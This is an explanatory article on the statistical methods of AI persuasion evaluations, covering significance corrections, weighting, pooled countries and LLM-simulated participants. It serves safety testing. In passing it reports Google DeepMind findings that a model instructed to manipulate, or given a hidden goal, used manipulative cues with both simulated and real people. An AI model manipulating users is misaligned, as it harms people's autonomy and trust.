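Hackenburg and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when they tested 14 participant traits as moderators. To apply it, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 14 tests, the limits are 0.05 × 1/14 = 0.0036 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/14 = 0.0071 for the second smallest, and so on. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

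The same researchers also looked for individual humans who could beat the AI. Of 318 estimates for human persuaders, 3 were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level. Chance would have produced about 16 if all the human persuaders had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, so these three are not evidence of exceptional talent. In a model that pulled each estimate towards the average for that type of persuader, the best human reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

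### What to preregister and report

*Developing Standards for Post-Hoc Weighting in Population-Based Survey Experiments* reviewed experiments in three major journals from 2000 to 2015 and found no standard procedure for weighting. It warns that researchers can therefore, knowingly or not, make weighting choices that give the result they want, and that weighting can itself introduce bias.

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, removes much of that freedom. For an AI persuasion evaluation, the plan should state:

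- the target population and the source of its figures;
- the traits to weight on, the method, and any cap on the weights;
- which weighting rule gives the main result, and why it fits the question;
- the groups to analyse separately, with a minimum number of participants in each;
- the correction for testing several groups;
- what happens if a group turns out to be empty.

In its persuasion experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six preregistered moderators, including trust in language models and familiarity with them. The main results came from 1,523 participants whose data the researchers had held out to test their predictions, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each set of six tests.

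A report of results should always include the unweighted effect, because it describes the people who took part and doesn't depend on any choice of weights. It should also give the weighted effect, the effective sample size and the largest weight. The last two help readers see whether a striking result comes from a handful of people with weights of 8 or 10.

The most useful table would give every group's effect, standard error and number of participants. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's weights could then apply their own. In the example, the standard errors are 1.9 points for graduates and 2.9 for others. A reader who wants to weight the two groups equally can calculate an effect of 10 points and a standard error of √(0.5² × 1.9² + 0.5² × 2.9²), or about 1.7, without data on individual participants.

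### Pooling countries

Evaluators who combine results from several countries without mentioning weights are still weighting each country by the number of people they recruited there. Akbulut and colleagues combined the data from their British, American and Indian participants into a single result for each outcome. Indian participants made up 27% of the sample, although India has nearly four fifths of the three countries' combined population.

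Suppose a model's effect were 10 points in both the UK and the US and 20 in India. Weighting by these sample sizes would give an average of 12.7 points, weighting the countries equally would give 13.3, and weighting by population would give 17.8. None of these is wrong, but the first average depends on how quickly recruitment went in each country or how much money was available for it, and it's hard to think of a question it answers.

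Odds ratios, which the Google DeepMind researchers used for their pooled results, complicate weighting further. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who do so divided by the number who don't. In the table, the AI doubles these odds in each of two invented countries of equal size.

| | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 33.3% | 2.0 |
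| Country B | 80% | 88.9% | 2.0 |
| Both combined | 50% | 61.1% | 1.6 |

The combined odds ratio is lower than the ratio in either country, even though the sampling is sound. Differences in percentage points, by contrast, average across countries. The AI adds 13.3 points in Country A and 8.9 in Country B, and the combined gain is their average, 11.1. Evaluators who pool countries should therefore calculate the AI's gain in percentage points within each country, then average the gains using weights chosen before seeing the results.

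## Can simulated people replace human participants?

Weighting can't supply the answers of people who never took part, but a language model can generate answers for them in seconds. A simulated participant is a language model instructed to respond as a particular kind of person would. In a persuasion evaluation, it rates a statement, talks to the model under test, and rates the statement again. Evaluators use simulated participants deliberately, unlike the automated respondents that may slip into online panels.

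Simulated people are attractive mainly because they are faster and cheaper to test than human participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used 7,290 simulated conversations in one comparison of six persuaders, while its analyses of real people used 255. Simulation also puts nobody at risk. Akbulut and colleagues simulated participants partly to get more conversations and partly so they could give the model harsher instructions than would be acceptable with people. Other researchers hope simulation will help them reach groups who rarely join studies.

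### How to build a simulated participant

The simplest way to simulate a participant is to give a language model a prompt with three parts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists these as a description of a person, the material to react to and a questionnaire. The description might be as short as "American women over 40".

A simulation can describe a person in more detail by using their own interview answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which researchers interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and gave each interview to a model. The models predicted people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves repeated their answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the model gets about 68% right.

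But most survey answers are stable, whereas persuasion evaluations measure change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with the individual people they were simulating, and the results were promising only when the model knew the person's initial belief. Even then, a small error in predicting people's final ratings may not mean that the model can predict persuasion. If people move by 3 points on average, a model that always predicts no change will usually be close.

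Moore and colleagues instead used a formula to change the simulated person's beliefs, which are linked by probabilities in a Bayesian network. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to think social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments and scores their strength. The formula then raises or lowers the probability of each belief, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

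### How simulated people compare with real ones

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran the same study on about 1,200 Americans, 1,200 simulations based on those people's traits and 1,200 invented personas. Each received environmental messages through a fixed text, a standard chat or a chat that began with personal questions. The table shows the average changes after the standard chat, converted to a 100-point scale.

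| Outcome | Humans | Simulations of those humans | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The last row is the strangest. A short chat can't change how much plastic somebody has been using, and the humans' answers hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the artificial participants gave the most socially desirable answers.

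Basing simulations on real people reduced the exaggeration in the first two rows but didn't remove it. The size of the error also varied, so an evaluator couldn't correct every result by dividing by the same number. The simulated people's intentions rose more than 15 times as much as the humans', but their support for climate policies rose only about three and a half times as much.

The human result is unusual, because many AI conversations in other experiments moved people by around ten points. The simulations might have looked accurate compared with those experiments. They may have reproduced the usual effect of chatbot persuasion but not this chatbot's failure to persuade.

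PersuasionTrace, the testing framework that Moore and colleagues built, includes a score for how human a simulated participant seems. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 0 to 100, using the transcript and the participant's belief ratings after every message. Across 50 conversations per group, ordinary simulated participants averaged 64.7, those with a Bayesian network 81.3, and real people 80.0.

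This score measures whether a conversation looks human to another language model, not whether a simulated person changes their mind as much as the real person would. The 1.3-point gap between the Bayesian version and real people is also small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the simulation was more humanlike than real people.

Moore and colleagues also ran a more direct test on a single claim. They started each simulation from a real participant's beliefs and compared its outcome with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian version and 14.5 for the ordinary one. Using a third real person's outcome as the prediction gave an error of 15.1 points.

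A real person's response can predict other people's responses less accurately than a simulation does, because people vary. Similarly, if you had to guess strangers' heights, always guessing the average would produce smaller errors, on average, than using the height of a random passer-by. A simulation could therefore score well by giving everyone a typical response, while missing the differences between people that an evaluator wants to study.

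Researchers can also test simulated people against real people's decisions about individual arguments. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI used in its earlier tests. In each pair, the original poster had credited only one reply with changing their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

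The models gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the minds of 42% of the human posters, but the models accepted only 24% of these replies. There were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The models gave too much weight to appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise. Replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion succeeded 57% of the time with people and 66% of the time with models. A simulated audience could make a chatbot that persuades mainly through emotion look safer than it is.

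The models' only information about each poster was the post itself, so fuller descriptions might have helped. The forum's users have also volunteered to have their minds changed, so they are an odd group to represent the public.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a model's messages to simulated participants. When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative cue in 64.5% of these messages, about twice the share with real participants. When given only a hidden goal, it used one in 22.3%, about two and a half times the share with real participants. The researchers think the difference probably arises because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. If the simulated conversations included some of the harsher instructions, that would also have raised the rates.

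### Screening before a human study

Simulation is easiest to defend when human participants will take part later, because their responses can expose the simulation's mistakes. For example, evaluators can use it to find faults in a questionnaire before giving it to people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a method in which researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether demographic groups might interpret a question differently.

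Researchers can also use simulated conversations to learn what a model might say before exposing people to it. Manipulative cues were more common in the DeepMind simulations than in conversations with human participants, but in both they increased when the instructions asked for manipulation. This makes the simulations useful as a warning, but not for estimating how often users would encounter manipulation.

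Using simulated participants to choose which models or strategies to test on people is riskier, because any that are wrongly rejected never get tested on people. Doudkin and colleagues compared seven strategies on 15,000 simulated participants and kept four, which then had little effect on the human participants. One rejected strategy was presenting scientific information. In the UK experiments, filling the conversation with facts was among the most persuasive strategies, so the simulation may have rejected the best candidate. The study can't show whether it did, because no human participants saw that version.

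For a safety test, the worst error is to clear a model that would persuade people. An evaluator should therefore run the screen with simulated participants on models that have already persuaded human participants, and count how many it misses. If it catches all 20 out of 20 such models, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. Including a few randomly chosen models with low screening scores in the human study would also show whether the screen still works on newer models.

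### Ranking models

Moore and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that simulations rank persuaders correctly, though a simulation could do so even if it exaggerated every effect. Five of their six persuaders were recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth only repeated that the claim was true or false, without giving reasons. It came second with ordinary simulated participants and first with those whose prompt also described the network of beliefs.

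In one case about internet censorship, repeating one sentence moved an ordinary simulated participant by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 1. The researchers didn't test the repeated sentence on people, but it is hard to believe it would persuade them better than nearly every leading model.

The repeater came last with the Bayesian version. This is more sensible, but it partly results from the design, because the formula gives more weight to messages with stronger arguments. The repeater's last place doesn't show that the other five are in the right order.

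Using several models to simulate the audience wouldn't settle the question either. In the Reddit study, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters, so they could all produce the same wrong ranking.

Before a simulation replaces human participants, it should reproduce a ranking of persuaders from a human experiment that its designers haven't used to adjust it. Three persuaders are too few, because a random order would match the human ranking one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five persuaders. The persuaders should differ clearly in how much they moved people, and one of them should be as bad as the repeater. Evaluators would need to repeat this check when a new model argues in a new way, or when a developer has trained a model to persuade the simulated audience.

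### Estimating the size of an effect

Hullman and colleagues report that simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.85 across 70 survey experiments, but that the simulated effects were too large. As with the deliberative polls, a high correlation doesn't mean the effects are the same size.

They also describe a comparison of simulations with 156 published psychology and management studies. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none. If one model had both of these rates, it would be about as likely to produce a significant result for a useless message as for one that works.

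The wording of the prompt can also change the result. When Chen, Chen and Li asked eight models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all of them became harder to persuade. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of judgements that wrongly accepted a reply fell from 37.6% to 8.6%. An evaluator who could choose between these prompts after seeing the results could make a persuader look strong or weak.

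Hullman and colleagues argue that matching human results in one setting can't guarantee an unbiased estimate in another. For that, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct a larger simulated one. In its simplest form:

calibrated effect = effect in the large simulated sample + (human effect − simulated effect for the same people)

Suppose the average opinion of 10,000 simulated participants shifts by 15 points. In a study of 500 people, the effect is 10 points, but simulating those same people gives an effect of 14 points. The simulation overestimates the effect by 4 points in this group, so the calibrated estimate is 15 + (10 − 14) = 11 points.

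How much this method reduces the number of participants needed depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers. If its predictions correlate with people's answers at r, the best version of the method can reduce the variance of the human estimate by a fraction of about r². With a correlation of 0.5, 500 participants would give about the same precision as 667 without the simulation; with a correlation of 0.2, they would match only about 521. If researchers already adjust for prior attitude, the simulation helps only by predicting differences in answers that prior attitude doesn't, and it may predict very little of that.

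The correction also works only for the population that the human sample represents. If the 500 people are all paid volunteers, the result is still an estimate for paid volunteers, even after adding 10,000 simulated members of the public.

### Standing in for a group nobody has tested

Simulation is most tempting for people whom researchers can't ethically expose to a harmful message, but its results are least informative for these people. To simulate how someone with dementia responds to a fraudulent chatbot, an evaluator has to either tell the model how such a person responds or accept an unsupported prediction. Either way, the result depends on an assumption about the behavior the test was meant to measure.

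A prompt can directly specify how easy a simulated person is to persuade, as in the DeepMind personas. Akbulut and colleagues combined high and low expertise with high and low resistance, and their prompt for the persona low in both describes someone who tends to accept the assistant's advice. They used these personas to study the model's responses, which is reasonable. But if an evaluator used them to measure persuasion, a finding that the least resistant persona was the easiest to persuade would only repeat the prompt.

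A more neutral description, such as "an 82-year-old widow who lives alone", hides the assumption without removing it, because the model generates her reactions from patterns in its training data, which may include stereotypes about gullible old people. Running the simulation 10,000 times would narrow the confidence interval around the simulated result but would not correct any such bias.

Researchers can check part of this by withholding from the simulation the results of a group they have already tested, such as people over 70, and seeing whether it predicts those results. If it does so for several groups, its prediction for a new group is more credible. But people over 70 who join a study are usually healthy enough to take part, so predicting their answers is little evidence that the simulation can predict the answers of people with dementia.

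Validating the simulation for the missing group would require evidence from its members. They could be tested on a harmless topic, as suggested earlier for vulnerable groups. If the simulation fails to predict even their responses on that topic, evaluators have no reason to trust its predictions about fraud. A successful simulation can help them decide which risks to investigate next, but it can't show that a model is safe for people who have never used it.
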